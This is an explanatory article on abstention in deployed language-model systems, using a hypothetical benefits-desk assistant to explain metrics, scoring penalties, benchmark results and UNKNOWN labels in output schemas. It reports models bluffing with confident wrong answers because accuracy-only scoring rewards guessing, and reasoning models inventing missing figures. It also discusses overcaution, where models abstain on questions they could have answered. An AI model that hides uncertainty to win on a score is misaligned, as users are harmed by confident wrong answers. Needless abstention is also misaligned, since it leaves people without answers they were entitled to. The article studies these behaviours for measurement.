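# Abstention and UNKNOWN labels in deployed language-model systems

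## What abstention is and how it is counted

Abstention is a system's decision not to answer a question because it is not sure enough of an answer. By default, a large language model responds to every question, whether or not it has the information to answer correctly. Developers can let a system abstain by having it reply that it does not know or output an explicit value such as UNKNOWN. Other software can read that value and act on it, for instance by searching more documents or passing the question to a member of staff. Operators can then track how often the system abstains, provided they have decided what to count.

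In a hypothetical example, a public agency runs an assistant that receives 1,000 questions a day about who qualifies for which benefit payment, how much they get and which form they need. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a collection of documents (here the agency's guidance) and puts the relevant passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. People can check the answers against those passages, but *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) notes that this method adds new ways to fail, in the search and in the selection of evidence.

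A question is answerable if the material available to the system is enough to settle it. On a typical day, the assistant receives 800 answerable questions and 200 unanswerable ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, distinguishes six scenarios, most of which a benefits desk would meet. The answer may not be known yet, as with next year's rates before the government sets them. The user may leave out a circumstance that decides the case, or write too vaguely to make the intent clear. Other questions ask for a personal view, such as whether an appeal is worth the trouble, concern a rule that changed after the agency last revised its guidance, or assume something false.

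### Abstention and its neighbours

Suppose a part-time student asks a system about housing support, but the guidance covers only full-time students. If the system replies "I can't find this in the guidance", that is a plain abstention. Several other kinds of reply look similar but need different fixes.

A system refuses when it declines to answer for reasons of policy or safety, whether or not it has the answer. For example, a user asks how to hide savings from a means test and the assistant replies, "I can't help with that." Better documents or a stronger model should not change this reply, but either might turn an abstention into an answer. Research papers often use one word for both. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the query is ambiguous, incomplete or beyond anyone's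 knowledge; the model is likely to get it wrong; or an answer would conflict with human values. Only the third is refusal as defined here.

Some evidence suggests that the three grounds are connected inside the model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ in a single slot. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. Another asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* or who wrote a novel that does not exist. A third asks for a tutorial on picking a lock or on planning a week's meals. For each ground, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activations across 64 pairs to get a direction they could add or subtract while the model ran. Adding the direction for one ground also changed how often the model abstained on the other two. They worked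 mainly with a four-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to deployed models. Still, an operator who tunes a model to refuse less would do well to measure its abstentions again afterwards.

A hedged answer, such as "You probably qualify, but I'm not certain," still gives the user an answer that can be right or wrong, so it should count as an answer. Wen and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both count expressions of uncertainty as abstention. That may suit a study of how models express doubt, but for a deployed system it removes every wrong answer containing "probably" from the error count, even though the hedge doesn't help a person who failed to claim a benefit because of that answer.

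A partial answer settles one part of a question and leaves another open, as in "You need the blue form. I can't tell you how long a decision takes." It is cleanest to record this as two questions, one answered and one not. A partial answer is different from a partially correct one, a category that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use in *AA-Omniscience* when they grade factual recall. They ask for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and a model that replies "25" is partially correct. Its reply is imprecise, but it hasn't withheld any part of the answer.

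A system that asks a clarifying question ("Do you live with a partner?") has abstained, because it has not answered yet, and the question is a separate step that follows the abstention. It helps to record the two steps separately, since a system can be right to abstain but then ask for the wrong detail. *Abstain-R1* (2026) separates them in training, with one reward for abstaining and another for a correct clarification afterwards.

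A technical failure, such as a search service timing out and leaving the user with a blank reply, involves no decision. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on short factual questions in which an empty or cut-off output counts as an error when the model answers directly. When a separate filter screens the answers, it rejects the broken ones and the system returns "I don't know", so the same fault counts as an abstention. Someone running a service needs a separate code for technical failures, or an outage will look like a sudden rise in abstentions.

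Sorting thousands of replies into these categories by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. The judge reads each question and reply and assigns a label, such as "abstained" or "answered", following written instructions that define what counts as an abstention. The judge's instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) count a request for clarification as an abstention, and also the reply "Leopards don't have wings" to a question that assumes they do. At the benefits desk, a correction like that would count as an answer, as long as the guidance supports it. Judges also make mistakes. The one that Kirichenko and colleagues used, a small model by Meta, was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. At that accuracy, a judge would mislabel 120 of the assistant's 1,000 daily replies,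 on a day with only 230 true abstentions.

### A predictor and a rule

However it words its reply, an abstaining system has one part that produces an answer and another that decides whether to use it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these the predictor and the rejector. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) writes them as a pair of functions (f, g). For an input x, the system returns f(x) if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. Usually g(x) = 1 when a confidence score s(x) exceeds a threshold γ. The choice of γ depends on how good the score is and how serious a mistake would be.

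The idea predates language models. Chow described the optimal rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, and the trade-off between errors and rejections, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces later work through El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 formalised the trade-off between making few errors and giving many answers, and Geifman and El-Yaniv, who applied it to deep learning under the name selective classification.

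Hendrickx and colleagues describe three ways to combine the predictor and the rejector. The rejector can filter inputs before the predictor runs, which at the benefits desk might mean screening out questions about taxes before they reach the model. It can come after the predictor and use its output, as a confidence threshold does. Or a single model can do both jobs, with abstention as one of its possible outputs, as when a model writes UNKNOWN. A filter in front takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it cannot catch a bad answer because it runs before the model answers.

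Four quantities describe how the pair performs:

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers.
- The abstention rate is the share on which it abstains, or one minus coverage.
- The selective error rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the system chose to answer. Many papers call it selective risk.
- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

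Coverage and the selective error rate are only meaningful together. An assistant that answered only one very easy question a day would have a selective error rate of zero. The rate would be undefined for an assistant that never answered, as Terven and colleagues point out, because the formula would divide by zero.

### The outcome table

The benefits assistant abstains on 150 of the 200 questions that its sources cannot settle and answers the other 50. It abstains on 80 of the 800 answerable questions and answers the other 720, 36 of them incorrectly. The layout below, with its five possible outcomes, follows Wen and colleagues.

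| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 684 | 36 | 80 | 800 |
| Not answerable | – | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 684 | 86 | 230 | 1,000 |

The dash is deliberate, because when the guidance doesn't settle a question, a reply that happens to be true is a lucky guess and counts as wrong.

The assistant answers 770 questions, so its coverage is 77% and its abstention rate is 23%. Of the 770 answers, 86 are wrong, a selective error rate of about 11%. The table also shows why calibration is a separate matter. If the assistant attached a confidence of 89% to every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because 684 of the 770 answers (89%) are correct, but having the same score on every answer would not help anyone find the 86 wrong ones.

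Papers use the same names for different fractions, so their published figures are not always comparable. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, divide abstentions by all questions, which gives the 23% above. Itai and colleagues also report an "abstention rate", but they divide only by the questions that call for abstention. By that definition, the same assistant's rate for the same day is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

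Error figures vary just as much. Jackson and colleagues define the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including abstentions. For the assistant that is 86 out of 316, or 27%, against a selective error rate of 11%. The hallucination rate can also mislead in the other direction, by understating how often a model's answers are wrong. In their 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates. That means it was wrong on about 22 questions in every 100, so more than half of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong, though the test was deliberately hard. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer on the screen needs the selective error rate.

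### Answerable, but wrong anyway

The 36 wrong answers in the top row are hard to classify. The guidance contained what the assistant needed to answer correctly, so it is unclear whether the assistant should have abstained.

If abstention is only for unanswerable questions, the assistant should have answered correctly instead of abstaining, and the fix lies in its search or its reading of the passages. But the person who received the wrong answer would have been better off with none. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) set out three ways to define when a model should abstain: when its training data lack the knowledge or take it from unreliable sources, when the model has not encoded the knowledge and cannot infer it, or when the answer it would give is wrong. They choose the third because users interact with a model's text, not its data or parameters. The older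 literature tends toward the same view. The ideal rejector described by Hendrickx and colleagues rejects the wrong predictions and keeps the rest.

The choice of standard changes the count of bluffing, which means answering a question on which the system should have abstained. The assistant bluffs 50 times a day by the first standard and 86 by the second. The second seems the better target for a deployed system, because wrong answers cause the harm. Counting the 50 separately from the other 36 is still useful, because better search could turn many of the 36 into correct answers but can't help with the 50 unless someone adds new material.

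The 80 abstentions on answerable questions have the same problem in reverse, because not all of them are overcautious. Overcaution is abstaining on a question the system could have answered correctly, and it would have got some of the 80 wrong. Madhusudhan and colleagues score every such abstention as a miss. Wen and colleagues are not quite consistent. Recall is the share of due abstentions that the system makes, and their formula counts wrong answers to answerable questions as cases where abstention was due, so the assistant scores 150 out of 236, or 64%. Precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and their formula treats all 80 as mistakes, so the assistant scores 150 out of 230, or 65%. Under these two formulas, an answerable question that the system would get wrong counts against it whether it answers or abstains.

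*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) comes closer to measuring overcaution itself. Its over-conservativeness score covers questions that a model declines after training but should have been able to answer correctly before. Calculating it requires a record of what the model would have said. The assistant was right on 95% of the answerable questions it did answer. At that rate, it would have been right on 76 of the 80 it declined. That estimate is probably too high, because a working rule abstains on the questions the assistant is least likely to get right.

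A direct count requires someone to grade the withheld answers, and how easy that is depends on the system's design. If a rule is applied to the predictor's output, each abstention has a draft answer, which the operator only has to store. When the model writes UNKNOWN itself, there may be no draft, and the operator has to run the 80 questions again with abstention switched off.

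## Why language models guess, and how scoring changes it

Language models often answer questions when they have little basis for an answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the initials PGGB stand for. All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

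Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, explain these plausible false answers, or hallucinations, in two steps. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, produces some of them even if the text contains no errors. Developers then try to reduce these errors with further training, but they measure their progress with tests on which guessing raises the score.

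Pretraining teaches models patterns more reliably than isolated facts. A model can spell a word it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be entirely new. The share of facts that appear once therefore indicates how many others never appeared at all.

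This result applies to a model straight after pretraining, when its probabilities tend to be well calibrated. It does not make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The second half of the argument covers why models so often fail to abstain.

### The break-even probability

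Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that picks a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever a model's beliefs about a question, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

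They also looked at ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know", and even there a guess may score higher. Its grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't make up for the lack of credit for "I don't know", because a model that got every question wrong and put its confidence at 0% each time would have perfect calibration.

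This review shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from it, because nobody in the study trained a model under two scoring rules and compared the results.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L.

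Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, t. To get the highest score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below.

| Penalty L | Break-even probability t |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 9, nine right answers offset one wrong one. Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving credit t for a blank, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a blank earns 75% credit, answering makes sense only when you are more than 75% sure. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 0, 1 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t), so both versions lead to the same decisions.

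The benefits assistant shows how much the penalty matters. On a normal day it gets 684 questions right and 86 wrong, and abstains on 230. If the agency switched abstention off, the assistant would also answer the 80 answerable questions it now declines, getting at most about 76 right, and the 150 unanswerable ones, where any answer counts as wrong. The daily total would then be, at best, about 760 right and 240 wrong.

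| Penalty L | Daily score with abstention | Daily score without abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 684 | 760 |
| 1 | 598 | 520 |
| 3 | 426 | 40 |
| 9 | −90 | −1,400 |

The version that always guesses scores 76 points higher on accuracy than the version that abstains. Deducting half a point for each wrong answer is enough to reverse the order. With a deduction of 9 points, even the version that abstains scores below zero, and the agency would do better with an assistant that never answered. This is because 11% of the answers the abstaining version gives are wrong, and at that penalty the score is negative whenever more than 10% are wrong.

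Somebody has to choose L, and no single value suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. They give the example of a lift's capacity limit, where a false answer does far more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. At the benefits desk, sending someone the wrong form delays them by a week or two, but wrongly telling them that they don't qualify could cost them a year's payments.

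### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and developers often quote a model's accuracy on it. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on the whole set. They asked each question twice, first as written and then with a note saying that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

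| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question as it stands | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question as it stands | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its selective error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 79%, against 57% for GPT-5-mini. Deducting more than about 0.08 of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI published a similar comparison in 2025, in which o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while a GPT-5 mini model was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

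The last row is the most informative. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, although this is approximate because some of its other answers may have changed between the two runs. So the model had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong, and its accuracy in the first run was lower than o4-mini's because it held back guesses, not because it had less knowledge.

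### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose printing the scoring rule next to each test question, which they call an open rubric. Students guess more in an exam than when a friend asks them for directions, because they know which situation they are in. A model given only the question has no information about how its answer will be judged. With an open rubric, it can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalized, and a developer can test whether it does both.

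Their experiment tests whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, then sees both responses and judges whether they agree. If the responses agree, the system returns the first one. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". They ran the check on four large models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table gives each model's average score per question, without the check and then with it.

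| | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, including by 13 points for Grok 4. A team that had to report accuracy would probably leave the check out, even though it prevents many wrong answers. With an open rubric, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

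The result at a penalty of 0 comes partly from the design. The model is instructed there never to abstain, so the system asks it to choose the better of its two responses instead of returning "I don't know." This method differs from the one in the first column. The second column also shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the model isn't told about the penalty. With the open rubric, the same system can win when errors are penalized without losing on accuracy.

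Including the rubric in the question also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold went up, but still not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

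The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one. As Kalai and colleagues concede, real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a rubric is closer to ordinary use.

### Why RiskEval found almost no adjustment

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried a similar idea and got a less encouraging result. In their test, RiskEval, they told the model that it was a careful expert test-taker and that it would score +1 for a correct answer, a negative penalty for an incorrect one and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN". They then asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They tested ten models, with penalties of up to 100, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a graduate-level science test) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

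The penalty made almost no difference. The models kept answering nearly everything, and their stated confidence stayed the same. Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain if that confidence was too low, but this changed very little.

Next they applied the break-even rule themselves, discarding afterward every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. This improved the scores considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 and the smaller GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost exactly zero. They divide the scores by 1 + L so that results at different penalties are comparable. They conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it.

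That conclusion seems too generous for the hardest questions. All ten models still had negative scores on Humanity's Last Exam after the correction, while a model that never answered would have scored zero. The confidence threshold for answering is 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, so the rule must have discarded nearly all its answers, and the improvement came mostly from abstaining. The models' confidence was also poorly calibrated on this exam. GPT-4.1-mini stated 91% on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. Most of the models were much better calibrated on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of only 6 points, but even there the best of them scored barely above zero at high penalties under the rule.

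In both studies, models facing heavy penalties answered far too many questions. The studies disagree about whether the models adjust to the penalties at all, but several differences in set-up could explain this.

One difference is the prompts' wording. Kalai and colleagues mostly told the model how much credit it would get for abstaining. That credit equals the confidence threshold for answering, so a model told "75%" didn't have to calculate the threshold. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 3 meant a threshold of 75%. Describing the scoring as a reward rather than a penalty probably doesn't explain the different results by itself, because Kalai and colleagues got similar scores when they tried penalties in a small side experiment. But their sample of the penalty wording also tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely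 to be correct. RiskEval's prompt also asks for the model's "best answer", which may discourage it from abstaining.

Another is the choice of models. Kalai and colleagues used four of the largest models of the time, while many of the ten in RiskEval were small or cheap. Size can't easily explain everything, though, because GPT-5-mini appears in both studies. Instructions can change how often that model abstains, since its abstention rate on SimpleQA dropped from 63% to under 2% when the prompt told it to guess.

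The questions also differ. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, such as the years in which somebody held an office, and a model may have a fairly clear signal that it cannot recall one. With a hard science problem, the model can work through the steps, and by the end it has an answer. The results on GSM8K's school problems are little evidence either way, since most of the models got nearly all of them right and had no reason to abstain.

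Given how GPT-5-mini behaved, the wording and the type of question look like better explanations than the models. Running both prompts on the same questions would settle it. Until then, an agency that writes "a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right answer is good" into its assistant's instructions should not assume that the sentence has any effect. It would be safer to state the threshold as a percentage and then measure whether the abstention rate changes.

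### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

The questions in SimpleQA and the RiskEval sets have answers, but about a fifth of those at the benefits desk don't. AbstentionBench tests how models handle unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues built it from 17 of the 82 existing datasets they reviewed, plus three they made by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. What remains might be a question about how many apples are left, with no starting number. The test also includes the original versions, so a model cannot do well by always abstaining.

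One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and several sizes of Llama, and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was about as good at abstaining as the version with 8 billion.

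Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. They compared each of two reasoning models with the ordinary model it was trained from, so the extra training was the main difference within each pair. Abstention got worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects that this training targets. When a problem had missing numbers, the reasoning models often made the numbers up and solved it.

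Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) helped it get more of the answerable problems right, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages, in which the model learns from example responses and then from preferences between responses. It fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies right-or-wrong scoring during training by rewarding the model for output that a program can check as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues offer the reward only as a hypothesis for the drop, and Tülu 3 is a single family. Still, the comparison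 is closer to a causal test than a survey of leaderboards is, because the same model got worse at abstaining after training that should encourage guessing. Developers can subtract points for wrong answers in training as well.

Both ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more often when a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, described the situations that call for abstention. Needless abstentions did not increase much. An operator can add such a prompt in an afternoon, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

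### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

The models in AbstentionBench are now old. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Jackson and colleagues, covers much newer ones, but its questions have known answers, so it cannot replace a test of unanswerable questions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs it. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, divided into 89 sub-topics that include taxation and public policy (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without a search tool (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version even though they have not got worse.

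The main result is a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These standings predate the release of GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy instead, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right), at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

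We can calculate the leading models' error rates from these figures. If Claude Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of questions and has a net score of 46, it must be wrong on 68 − 46 = 22%. The remaining 10% are abstentions and partially correct answers.

The page lists only the top three accuracies, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is not among them, so it has to be calculated. If a is the share it gets right and w the share it gets wrong, the net score gives a − w = 0.54 and the hallucination rate gives w = 0.11(1 − a). Substituting for w gives 1.11a = 0.65, so a is about 0.59 and w about 0.05.

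| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or partially correct | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Selective error rate | about 24% | about 7% |

(The selective error rates leave out partially correct answers, and the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon add up to 101% because of rounding.)

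Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but about one in four of its answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and they score the same when that penalty is a little over half a point. With a 3-point penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, assuming that neither changed its behaviour. An agency choosing a model for its benefits desk would learn more from the two error rates than from the eight-point gap in net score. It should still run its own test, because its assistant answers from documents and these models answered from memory.

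A net score can also hide a change in behaviour. On the earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Applied to the share of questions each model did not get right, those rates mean that wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the newer model would have done clearly worse. Anthropic reports much the same for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gets more right and more wrong, and has a slightly lower net score.

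Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate in one score can also create odd incentives, because a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. In its overall index of model intelligence, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. On 1,000 questions, a model with Claude Fable 5.1's results would get 680 right, 220 wrong and 100 neither. If it then correctly answered ten of the questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its 220 wrong answers would be a share of the 310 questions it didn't get right, instead of 320, so its hallucination rate would rise by 2.2 points, subtracting 0.11. The index would fall by about 0.01, even though the model gave no more wrong answers.

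The hallucination rate is least useful on its own. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current list, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. In a more extreme case, a leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues for the earlier version of the test put MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, in first place with a hallucination rate of 1%.

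MiniCPM5-1B reached its 1% hallucination rate by abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. Together, these figures mean that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly and roughly 1% incorrectly. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have had a higher net score and a lower hallucination rate.

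MiniCPM5-1B abstained on nearly every question, which Artificial Analysis calls more honest than guessing. That is probably true for a model that can answer so few questions correctly. A similar model from the same lab scored −85, which means it answered at most 7.5% of the questions correctly and at least 85% incorrectly. By abstaining, MiniCPM5-1B avoided giving users a great many wrong answers while losing few right ones.

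The larger model, MiniCPM5-2B, is harder to defend. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of the full set right and had a net score of −12, so it got about 20% of the full set wrong. Its hallucination rate was 22%, compared with 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same version of the test. But MiniCPM5-2B was wrong on about 70% of the questions it answered, compared with about 26% for Claude Fable 5.1.

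## Giving the model an UNKNOWN label with written criteria

Many language-model systems choose a value from a list instead of writing a reply. A classifier sorts messages by topic, a data extractor fills in form fields, and a judge passes or fails another model's answer. If the list has no value such as UNKNOWN, the model cannot abstain.

Suppose the benefits agency has a model tag each question with one of its twelve benefits, so that the assistant searches only the relevant guidance. If someone asks about a parking permit, the model still has to pick one of the twelve, perhaps disability support, since the two often come up together. That tag looks exactly like a correct one, so the assistant searches the wrong guidance and nobody can see why. A data extractor has the same problem when a form requires a date of birth and the letter doesn't contain one.

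In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models that labelled Bengali social media posts from fixed lists relied heavily on a few fallback labels. They may have done so because they had no way to signal uncertainty, or because safety training made them reluctant to call a post hateful or sarcastic. The study does not establish the cause, but proposes an "Uncertain" label for future work.

Judges also need an "Unknown" option. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, recommends telling a grading model to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't make up a grade. For example, if a judge has to decide whether the guidance supports one of the assistant's answers, but a fault has left the guidance passages out of its input, both "pass" and "fail" would be guesses.

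### Adding the label to a prompt and a schema

The prompt needs to include UNKNOWN as a value and explain when to use it. Many systems also use structured output, where the developer supplies a schema of allowed fields and values and the provider's software blocks anything else. In those systems, the schema must include UNKNOWN too. If the schema allows only the twelve benefits, the model must output one of them even when the prompt tells it to write UNKNOWN.

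```json
"benefit": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["HOUSING", "DISABILITY", "CHILD", "...", "UNKNOWN"]
}
```

A named value is better than an empty field because an empty field could mean that the model abstained, that the field doesn't apply or that the request failed halfway, and the software reading it can't distinguish these cases.

Knowing which component produced the label also helps. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (2025), a language model checks a classifier's work by choosing among the classifier's five most likely classes. The paper suggests including "unk", for declining to classify, among the five. But the classifier can also output "unk", so the five may already include it, and a count of "unk" labels alone would combine the classifier's abstentions with the language model's.

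### Offering the option without criteria

Models differ widely in how they use an abstention option that comes with no instructions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added such an option to about 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA and AMBOSS. They also used a language model to remove the most important clue from each question, to imitate a patient who leaves something out. In the prompt, they told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, but didn't explain when to abstain.

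These are results for five of the models on AMBOSS, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning:

| | Right, no abstention option | Right, with the option | Abstained, full question | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 55% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 48% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 34% | 37% | 45% |

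(The two middle columns are for full questions.)

None of the four OpenAI models in the study abstained on either collection. With the clue missing, GPT-4.1 still answered 60% of the questions correctly, but it got the other 40% wrong when it could have abstained. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, abstained on more than a third of the full questions and lost 11 points of accuracy. Removing the clue raised its abstention rate by only 9 points, so it wasn't abstaining mainly where information was missing.

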